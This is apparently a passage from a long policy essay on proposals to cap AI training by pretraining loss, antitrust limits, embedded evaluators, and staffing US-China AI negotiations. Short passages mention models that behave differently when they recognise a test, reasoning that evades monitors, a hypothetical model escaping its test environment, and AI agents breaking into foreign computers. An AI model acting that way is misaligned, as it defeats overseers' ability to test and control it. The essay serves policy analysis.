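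Outsiders can't observe a model's loss the way they can observe a data center. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training, and that its essays on the subject name no outside verifier. Unless someone else could run the test, a limit based on loss would depend on trusting each company's word.

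The figures also depend on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models have the same total loss on a passage, 100 units. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.00 per token, and one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.77, though they predict the text equally well. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to a limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that nobody had proposed a specific limit and that adjusting for tokens was easy. They were right, since engineers can calculate the loss per character instead, but Pachocki's rivals still had to explain why his measure needed an adjustment.

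### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which praised OpenAI for publishing data that laboratories rarely share and gave Anthropic's own figures. On Anthropic's scale, loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The two companies' scales are not comparable because each tests on its own code.

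Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool and a poor speed limit. His first objection concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Pretraining loss cannot register anything a model learns there. He set the loss figures beside an index that Anthropic calculates from many capability tests:

| Model | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
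|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's scale) | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's scale) | 140.5 |

If developers had agreed never to go below 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its pretraining loss look worse by changing the final phase of pretraining, adding a second training goal, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes would do little harm to the finished product, and customers do not pay for pretraining loss. A company that wanted to look weak on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results, and auditors could catch the lie.

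If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in 10,000, that token adds 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 10,000) to the total loss before averaging. A developer who arranged this for one token in every hundred would raise the average loss by about 0.08, which is the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but to detect subtler ones they would have to examine a company's training methods and data.

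Kaplan's most serious objection is that if pretraining were capped, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and intense training can magnify a mistake in how any one of them gives rewards. As evidence, he cited automated tests for bad behavior in which four recent Claude models did better the stronger their pretraining was. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67, where lower is better.

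Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2, which did best, was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. He accepts OpenAI's concern that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down where people could monitor it, but he thinks the monitoring models will improve too.

### How much would a cap slow things down?

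An independent estimate supports part of Kaplan's case. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed level of perplexity, they gained about 6.9 points a year on a standard capability index, while the best such models gained 13.3. A cap on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most. The real effect might be smaller, because the estimate comes from a period without a cap, and companies that could not improve pretraining would presumably work harder on everything else.

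Larsen and colleagues still think a cap would be better than nothing. They worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and that these discoveries could leak or lead to a sudden jump once somebody lifted or broke the cap. They would therefore restrict that research too. They also point out that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance.

The two chief scientists disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki himself had listed the gap in reinforcement learning as a weakness, and he proposed using perplexity together with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a good reason not to base limits on loss alone. Both proposals share the weakness of needing a trustworthy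 outsider to check the numbers.

Neither has settled what would allow a company to go past a limit. Pachocki's example of such a condition is a replacement for the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If that is right, a first limit would either hold for a long time or give way to commercial pressure.

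### Scientists who are also bosses

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors that can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Their chief scientists are in a different position from the physicists on the American panel in 1958, who knew how to detect a bomb but did not own any and had to wait for instructions. Kaplan helped found the company whose models he measures, and Pachocki directs research at his company. Both have the data, understand it and have some power to act on it, but every limit they suggest would affect their employers' business.

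Their proposals can be read in that light. Before any adjustment, Pachocki's measure would have made Anthropic look closer to the limit than OpenAI. Kaplan's reply defends the freedom to train larger models, and his company's newest unreleased model had just recorded its best loss yet. But some evidence counts against this cynical reading. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The companies reported both decisions themselves, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much the delays set them back.

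A subtler danger is that the first figure becomes fixed, as the 1958 experts' recommendations did. Pachocki published his range of 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast, but a hurried negotiator might treat it as the obvious place to set a limit, even though it depends on a test that only OpenAI can run.

Less senior employees have also spoken up. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories could not commit their employers, just as the scientists who signed Pauling's petition against nuclear tests could not commit a government. But they were asking for limits on the work that paid their salaries. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.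 That vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign. The argument over compute and perplexity shows how quickly people can start to disagree once somebody proposes a specific mechanism.

### Regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own plan for legislation on November 30. It would require risk assessments and independent audits, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and let the government block training runs or releases. These details come from an Axios column summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The timing was also political, since Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

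David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion, that the companies wanted to block new competitors. The charge is somewhat persuasive for audits and risk assessments, because a large company can spread their cost over far more sales than a small one. It is less persuasive for a cap on the most capable models, which would hold back the leaders first and give weaker rivals time to catch up. The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Still, a company that helps choose the measure will know how to comply with it before others do.

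Sacks had made a different argument in September, that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's six-week delay shows that this is true of one company acting alone, but it is much less clear for several companies acting together.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids many agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement among AI companies not to build better models could look like one. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. An opinion piece that The Patriot Post republished as *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) called the waiver a way to "form a cartel."

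On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Because the plaintiffs based their claim on public statements, the suit could discourage scientists from discussing limits openly. Two months later, Pachocki and Kaplan, senior employees of competing companies, publicly compared ways to restrain their products. Kaplan said laboratories could adopt Pachocki's idea "individually." Separate promises are easier to defend in court than a joint one, whether or not he chose the word for that reason.

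Separate promises are also easier to abandon. If one company drops its limit, the others have no contract to enforce and may feel they have to follow. A law would solve both problems, because a company that obeys a legal limit is not conspiring with anyone. Altman, however, said in September that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let scientists agree on a shared test, but it would probably not cover an agreement to stop at a particular score.

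### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Kaplan relies on them to test unreleased models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

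These terms resemble managed access, except that the company being inspected wrote the rules. Redaction matters most when outsiders need the confidential figure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspected that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contained loss figures like those OpenAI had just published. Calvin had no inside information, and Anthropic released its figures four days later. If he was right, METR's staff could have compared the two companies before then but could not have told the public the result.

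Embedded evaluators still fix some of the problems with self-reported scores. They could run the same test on every company's models, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare such a test fairly easily. They could also look for the tricks that Kaplan described. But they depend on their hosts, as the American seismologists in Kazakhstan did, because a company can presumably decline to invite them again. They report to the public and the company, and no government has to act on their findings. A foreign government would also have little reason to trust evaluators whom an American company had chosen.

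### Who was listening

Specialists praised OpenAI for publishing sensitive figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a frequent critic of the company, thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do so. Anthropic published its own figures 12 days after OpenAI. Pachocki had acknowledged that his data would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and that risk made the disclosure more convincing. The figures also reflected well on both companies, though, since the companies revealed that they had stronger models than any on sale.

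McCandlish's disclosure about compute is a better example of speaking candidly against one's own interest. It showed that laws Anthropic was prepared to obey might miss most of its models. This strengthened the case for the lower threshold the company wanted, which would also bind Anthropic. The disclosure also supports the case against having any compute threshold, because it is the best evidence so far that compute is a poor guide to a model's ability.

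Opponents of agreements have used other disclosures to support their case. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and in April 2026 that Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws. Dodge and Hochberg cite the first report as evidence that Beijing's talk of cooperation is insincere, and the second to ask why an adversary would want meaningful regulation. Supporters of an agreement could cite the same reports to argue that one is urgent.

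Politicians were harder to persuade than specialists. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took the companies' appeals of November 30 as an admission that the companies did not trust themselves or each other. But in *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) had reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly regarded outspoken AI leaders as a political liability. Specialists could check the loss curves against what they already knew about the models, while a senator who hears a chief executive warn about his own product has to judge whether the executive is frightened or trying to sell something.

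## How states and AI companies can staff the talks

Politicians who can't tell whether an AI executive is really afraid or trying to sell something need their own advisers. Presidents needed them too during the nuclear test-ban talks. Jacobson and Stein end their history of those talks with advice on whom a government should hire and how it should use them. They warn that a single case is a weak basis for general rules, but most of their advice also fits later negotiations.

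### Advisers who disagree

Jacobson and Stein thought the President's Science Advisory Committee, with about twenty members, was large enough to supply a range of views but still needed a good way to pass its disagreements on to the president. They liked congressional hearings partly because scientists who disagreed had to face each other there, so politicians could see which points both sides accepted. A president who hears several scientists has to choose between them as part of the job.

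Even a committee of twenty advisers can lack an important specialty. Physicists dominated the committee, and it had no seismologist until 1962, four years after the Geneva experts had found that underground tests were the hardest to detect. Although officials could consult seismologists elsewhere in the government, Jacobson and Stein argue that the right specialist also has to be present when the committee weighs the evidence and drafts its recommendation. A panel made up only of machine-learning researchers could repeat the mistake, because an agreement about chips needs people who have run data centers and one about incidents needs people who have investigated break-ins.

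Diplomats need what Jacobson and Stein call "scientific literacy." When a scientist says, "On the basis of one experiment, we think that," the listener has to know how often such early estimates change. Junior officials need this knowledge as much as ministers do, because an official who doesn't see why a question matters may never raise it with superiors. An AI negotiator should know, for example, that some models behave differently when they recognize a test, so a good score may be weaker evidence than it seems. The negotiator doesn't have to be able to train a model.

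Scientists also need clear instructions. At the 1958 conference, the American scientists in effect set the American threshold themselves. At the next year's talks on tests in space, they protected themselves by insisting on more careful wording and on recommending several alternative systems. A government can help by saying beforehand whether its experts may recommend something or should only describe the options.

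Whoever schedules the talks should also check when relevant experiments are due. The second working group of 1959 spent weeks arguing about whether a cavity could muffle an explosion. It broke up on December 18, one day after the first major American experiment on that question. If the group had waited until spring to meet, the scientists could have argued about experimental results.

### Where governments keep their experts

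During the test-ban talks, most of the scientists who helped make American security policy worked for the Atomic Energy Commission or the Defense Department. The State Department could borrow them, but borrowed scientists tend to keep the priorities of the agency that lent them. Harold Brown's career suggests how much a scientist's job can affect his position. Brown did some of the basic calculations for the Geneva network, ran the Livermore weapons laboratory from 1960 to 1961, and then took charge of research at the Pentagon. In 1963 he testified for the Moscow Treaty, in effect against his former colleagues. Jacobson and Stein speculate that his new post explains his stance, because it made him weigh costs every day, while many Livermore scientists tended to argue that cost didn't matter in national defense.

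The United States created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961. The agency had its own scientific advisers, and its director joined the small committee of senior officials that worked out test-ban policy, giving the committee a member whose job was to argue for agreements. Decisions came faster after that, though Jacobson and Stein give more credit to Kennedy's interest in a treaty. In April 1999 the government abolished the agency and moved its work into the State Department, six months before the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban.

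The State Department then cut its own staff, laying off more than 1,300 people in July 2025. Its reorganization that year also merged the arms control bureau with the nonproliferation bureau. The layoffs don't explain why American envoys apparently met the Iranians in Geneva in February 2026 without an American nuclear specialist, since the national laboratories still employed plenty of them.

Jacobson and Stein knew that hiring scientists for the State Department would not work well. A scientist who stays for years falls behind in the field, one who comes briefly spends much of the time learning the job, and a promising young researcher has little reason to come. They instead suggested a national scientific institute, perhaps an enlarged Bureau of Standards, where scientists could do their own research and take short assignments with diplomats.

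The bureau later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where the Commerce Department put its new AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain founded a similar body in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute. Evaluators at such institutes are the obvious people to lend to a delegation because they test new models themselves, which keeps their knowledge current.

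In October 2026, Trump created a task force on AI where experts could also work. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Intelligence agencies may know more than anyone else in government about Chinese AI, but Chinese engineers would have good reason to say very little to a delegation staffed from those agencies.

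China has spread similar work across existing institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab and presents itself abroad as the counterpart of the Western testing bodies. Its members have specialists, who need permission to talk officially. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying in October that it "matters a lot" to have Beijing's approval for an official dialogue, even one that starts small.

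Economic officials lead the talks for now. When Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York in September, the top item on their agenda was a tariff truce due to expire in November, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). A treasury secretary can borrow an evaluator from the Commerce Department as easily as a diplomat can, but a meeting about tariffs may leave no time for the evaluator's questions.

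### Training negotiators

Few working diplomats have negotiated an arms control treaty. Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, estimates that the United States and Russia were in negotiations for all but about five of the years from 1969 to 1991, but for only about five of the years since. Most of the people who remember how such negotiations work will soon have retired.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, started a fellowship to pass on what treaty negotiators know. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino, 2025) is a participant's account of its first year. The program split 20 early- and mid-career people, including engineers, into five groups, each assigned a treaty to study. Each group wrote a paper from original sources, then briefed the others alongside someone who had played a key part in negotiating the treaty. Cortino's group studied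 the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads, which had no verification rules, and learned more from interviews than from the text.

It is too early to know whether any of the fellows will negotiate a treaty, but the method would suit AI well because engineers could learn how negotiators work while diplomats got used to asking engineers questions. Such a course should also cover failed talks, because a group that reconstructed the quarrels of 1959 would learn things it couldn't learn from studying a successful treaty.

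### What companies can do

A few companies hold much of what governments need to know about advanced AI. Kimmel wants governments to use that knowledge but make the decisions themselves, and he suggests that they start by asking in public. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington invited comments on a planned US–China Board of Trade. It could do the same for AI, he writes, and ask which safety efforts would work less well without the other government. Written comments would also put each company's wishes on record before the talks, which would make it easier to notice when a company's technical advice matched those wishes.

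A company that advises negotiators should decide who speaks about what. A safety researcher can describe what a model did in tests, and a policy representative can say which rule the company wants. Commercial staff may need to check the material for trade secrets, but they shouldn't edit the findings. There is a precedent at the American weapons laboratories, where by tradition nobody vets the directors' testimony. Few companies would go that far, but a company could at least promise to let its researchers say when they disagree with its position.

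Experts should disclose more than the name of their employer. When they recommend a limit, they should say whether they own shares in an AI company, which of its current and planned models the limit would cover, and whether the company already complies. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but disclosing them helps listeners see where it might be biased.

If AI companies lent employees to the government, that would solve the problem of outdated knowledge, but it raises legal questions. Under American law, federal employees generally may not work on matters that would affect their own finances, so an engineer with shares in an AI laboratory would have to sell them or get a waiver. The engineer would also see what rival companies tell the government, so a sensible agreement would keep the engineer off competing projects for some months after returning to the company. That restriction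 makes the job less attractive, and governments may have to offer compensation.

Antitrust law also limits what rival companies can safely discuss with each other, although American courts generally let competitors lobby the government together. The safest arrangement is for a government agency to call the meeting, collect each company's figures separately, and publish only the comparison. Evaluators who already work inside several companies could gather the figures in the same format from each one.

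Company scientists who meet Chinese officials face other limits. The Logan Act of 1799 bars unauthorized Americans from negotiating with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, though no court has ever convicted anyone under it. Export controls matter more in practice, because an engineer can violate them just by explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague. A company should have a lawyer go through the topics with its scientists beforehand, so that they know what they may discuss.

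### Rules for candor

Candid experts do the most damage when they answer questions that their own government has not settled. Before a delegation leaves, its leaders should decide how much risk they can accept, which secrets they can share, and what they will offer if a finding turns out badly.

The United States did this well in July 1960. The Soviets worried that American nuclear explosions for seismic research would serve as weapons tests, so Washington proposed a pool of old bombs from all three nuclear powers, with each country free to examine the inside of any bomb before an experiment. American law did not allow that, so officials first got tentative consent from the congressional committee on atomic energy. As a result, American scientists did not have to guess what their government was willing to reveal. The Soviet Union would not contribute any bombs, and the plan failed.

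In informal conversation, experts can safely explain methods, discuss published results and ask questions. They should avoid mentioning any number that the governments are still bargaining over, since a scientist's hopeful remark can sound like an offer, as it apparently did in Moscow in 1962. Jacobson and Stein add that open societies always send mixed signals. Some Americans spoke more harshly than official policy and others more mildly, and Soviet leaders could take the milder remarks as a sign that the United States would make concessions if they waited. The simplest protection is for experts to say at the start that they don't speak for their government. Afterward, both sides can write a short joint record of what each said.

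A written finding should include the evidence behind it. The 1958 experts could have written that their estimate of detection range came from one 1.7-kiloton explosion, and that a few more tests might change it a great deal. An AI evaluator could write that a model broke out of its test environment in 3 of 200 trials, that all the trials used one company's software, and that nobody had yet repeated them.

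Scientists who disagree have to decide how to report it. In May 1960, American, British and Soviet seismologists were meeting to plan joint research when a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. The Soviet government then dropped its part of the program, which made a joint report impossible. Frank Press opposed separate public reports because publishing them "broadcasts to the world that the scientists have disagreed," so each group reported privately to its own diplomats. This avoided a public quarrel like the one of the previous December, but left outsiders unable to judge who was right. A better report would list the points both sides accept and those they dispute, with the reason for each dispute. Even scientists under strict orders can often agree on such a list.

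A delegation also needs someone to correct mistakes. This could be its chief technical adviser, who would tell the government first and the other side within, say, two weeks. That would leave time to work out a remedy and make the news less likely to leak first. The Americans offered no remedy when they presented their new seismic data in January 1959. The adviser shouldn't need permission from officials whose position the correction would hurt. Bethe's correction of his own calculations in 1959 is a good model.

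### An example: a team for AI incident warnings

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. EconoTimes points out that they have not said publicly what either side should do after receiving a warning. The hypothetical team below shows how the United States could staff talks on the details.

| Member | Where the member works | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
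| Lead negotiator | Treasury or State Department, with direct access to the president | What can I commit the United States to? |
| Incident investigator | Government cybersecurity agency | How quickly can we tell an AI agent acting alone from an attack by a government? |
| Model evaluator | Government AI testing body | Could the same thing happen with other models, including Chinese ones? |
| Crisis-line officer | Military or diplomatic operations center | Who answers at 3 a.m., and what may that person say? |
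| Technical interpreter | State Department | Do the English and Chinese terms cover the same events? |
| Lawyer | Commerce Department | Which facts can we share without breaking export controls or exposing trade secrets? |
| Company engineers (on call at home) | The largest AI developers | What records does a company keep, and how soon can it hand them over? |
| Intelligence analyst (at home) | Intelligence agency | What would China learn from each warning, and could it send a false one? |
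| Official skeptic (at home) | Any agency that doubts the plan | What is the best reason not to sign? |

The investigator's answer affects everyone else's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies report 300 unexplained actions by AI agents in a year. In 60 of these an agent contacted a computer in China, and in 6 it broke in. If the government sends a warning on the same day for all 60, it covers every break-in, but only one warning in ten is about a real break-in, and Chinese officers may stop taking them seriously. If it waits three days for engineers to read the logs, it might send 7 warnings, 5 of them about real break-ins. Those warnings are far more reliable, but one break-in goes unreported, and for three days Chinese officials can only guess who is attacking them.

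The team could send a short notice on the first day, marked as unconfirmed, and a fuller report on the third. The investigator can estimate the number of false alarms, but the lead negotiator has to decide how many are acceptable.

The interpreter would have to deal with the dispute over terminology, which extends to the warning channel. The Chinese announcement, as reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), promised a channel for "AI-related incidents," not "SI incidents." Kimmel warns of a similar problem with Xi's call for AI that is "secure and controllable," which can mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. If the team doesn't settle such terms early, the governments may later accuse each other of hiding incidents they never thought they had to report.

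Before the first meeting, the Americans should send Beijing their list of specialties and ask for a matching list, so that investigators meet investigators and the talks avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva in 2024. If China declines, the Americans will at least know before they travel.

Chan suggests beginning with "selective sharing," which could include discussing incidents that are already public. The two teams could practice on one, such as the OpenAI model that got into an Australian government service in June 2026. Each team would write the warning it would have sent, or explain why it would have sent none, and then they would compare answers. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and the differences would show which parts of the definition still needed work. Seismologists found many of the weaknesses in their monitoring system through similar trial runs in the 1980s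 and 1990s.

The crisis-line officer has to plan for times when the two governments are angry with each other, because misunderstandings are most dangerous then. If both governments accept the arrangement, a junior officer who can acknowledge a warning without waiting for political approval might prevent another unanswered call like the one about the balloon in 2023.

The team should also keep meeting after the agreement starts. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Washington and Moscow had a special commission for disputes. Sokov complains that as the treaty collapsed, the two governments mostly relied on occasional meetings and public statements rather than the commission. He can't say whether using it would have saved the treaty.

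### The case against more experts

Expert work takes time, and opponents of an agreement can exploit the delay. The American government needed a month and a half just to accept the 1959 report on tests in space as technically correct. Officials who disliked the test ban also found it convenient to support plans for an enormous international control organization, because it let them work against the treaty without openly attacking it. An opponent of a deal with China could demand proof that every advanced chip is accounted for. Negotiators can test such a demand by asking what evidence would satisfy the person making it. If no evidence would, the objection is political and the leaders should deal with it themselves.

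Kimmel reports a similar point from critics of Beijing, who think China benefits from long negotiations that change nothing. He adds that either government might want the appearance of talks. A deadline for each technical task would help, though one set too early can force experts to guess. Sokov thinks impatience is the greater danger. During the talks on the first START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, negotiators sometimes rejected a proposal only because the side that wrote it had not understood their concerns. Long discussion allowed negotiators to rewrite such proposals.

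Giving more people access to secrets also raises the chance of a leak, and each government will be looking for the other's weaknesses. That is a good reason to keep the traveling team small and leave company engineers on call at home. The team should still include someone who understands the subject, because a negotiator without experts may give away something valuable without noticing.

Government experts can also crowd out other people. Jacobson and Stein noticed that as the arms control agency gathered more technical detail, outsiders with radical ideas found it harder to enter the field. An AI agency that kept its test results secret would probably have the same effect. If it published what it safely could, academics could check its work.

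James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, raised a different objection at the October discussion. He said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, partly because the data for such negotiations don't exist. He prefers talks on standards, principles and guidelines. If he is right, states would have little use for a large delegation of verification specialists. An agreement on incident warnings would need far fewer people, and its records would start to supply some of the missing data.
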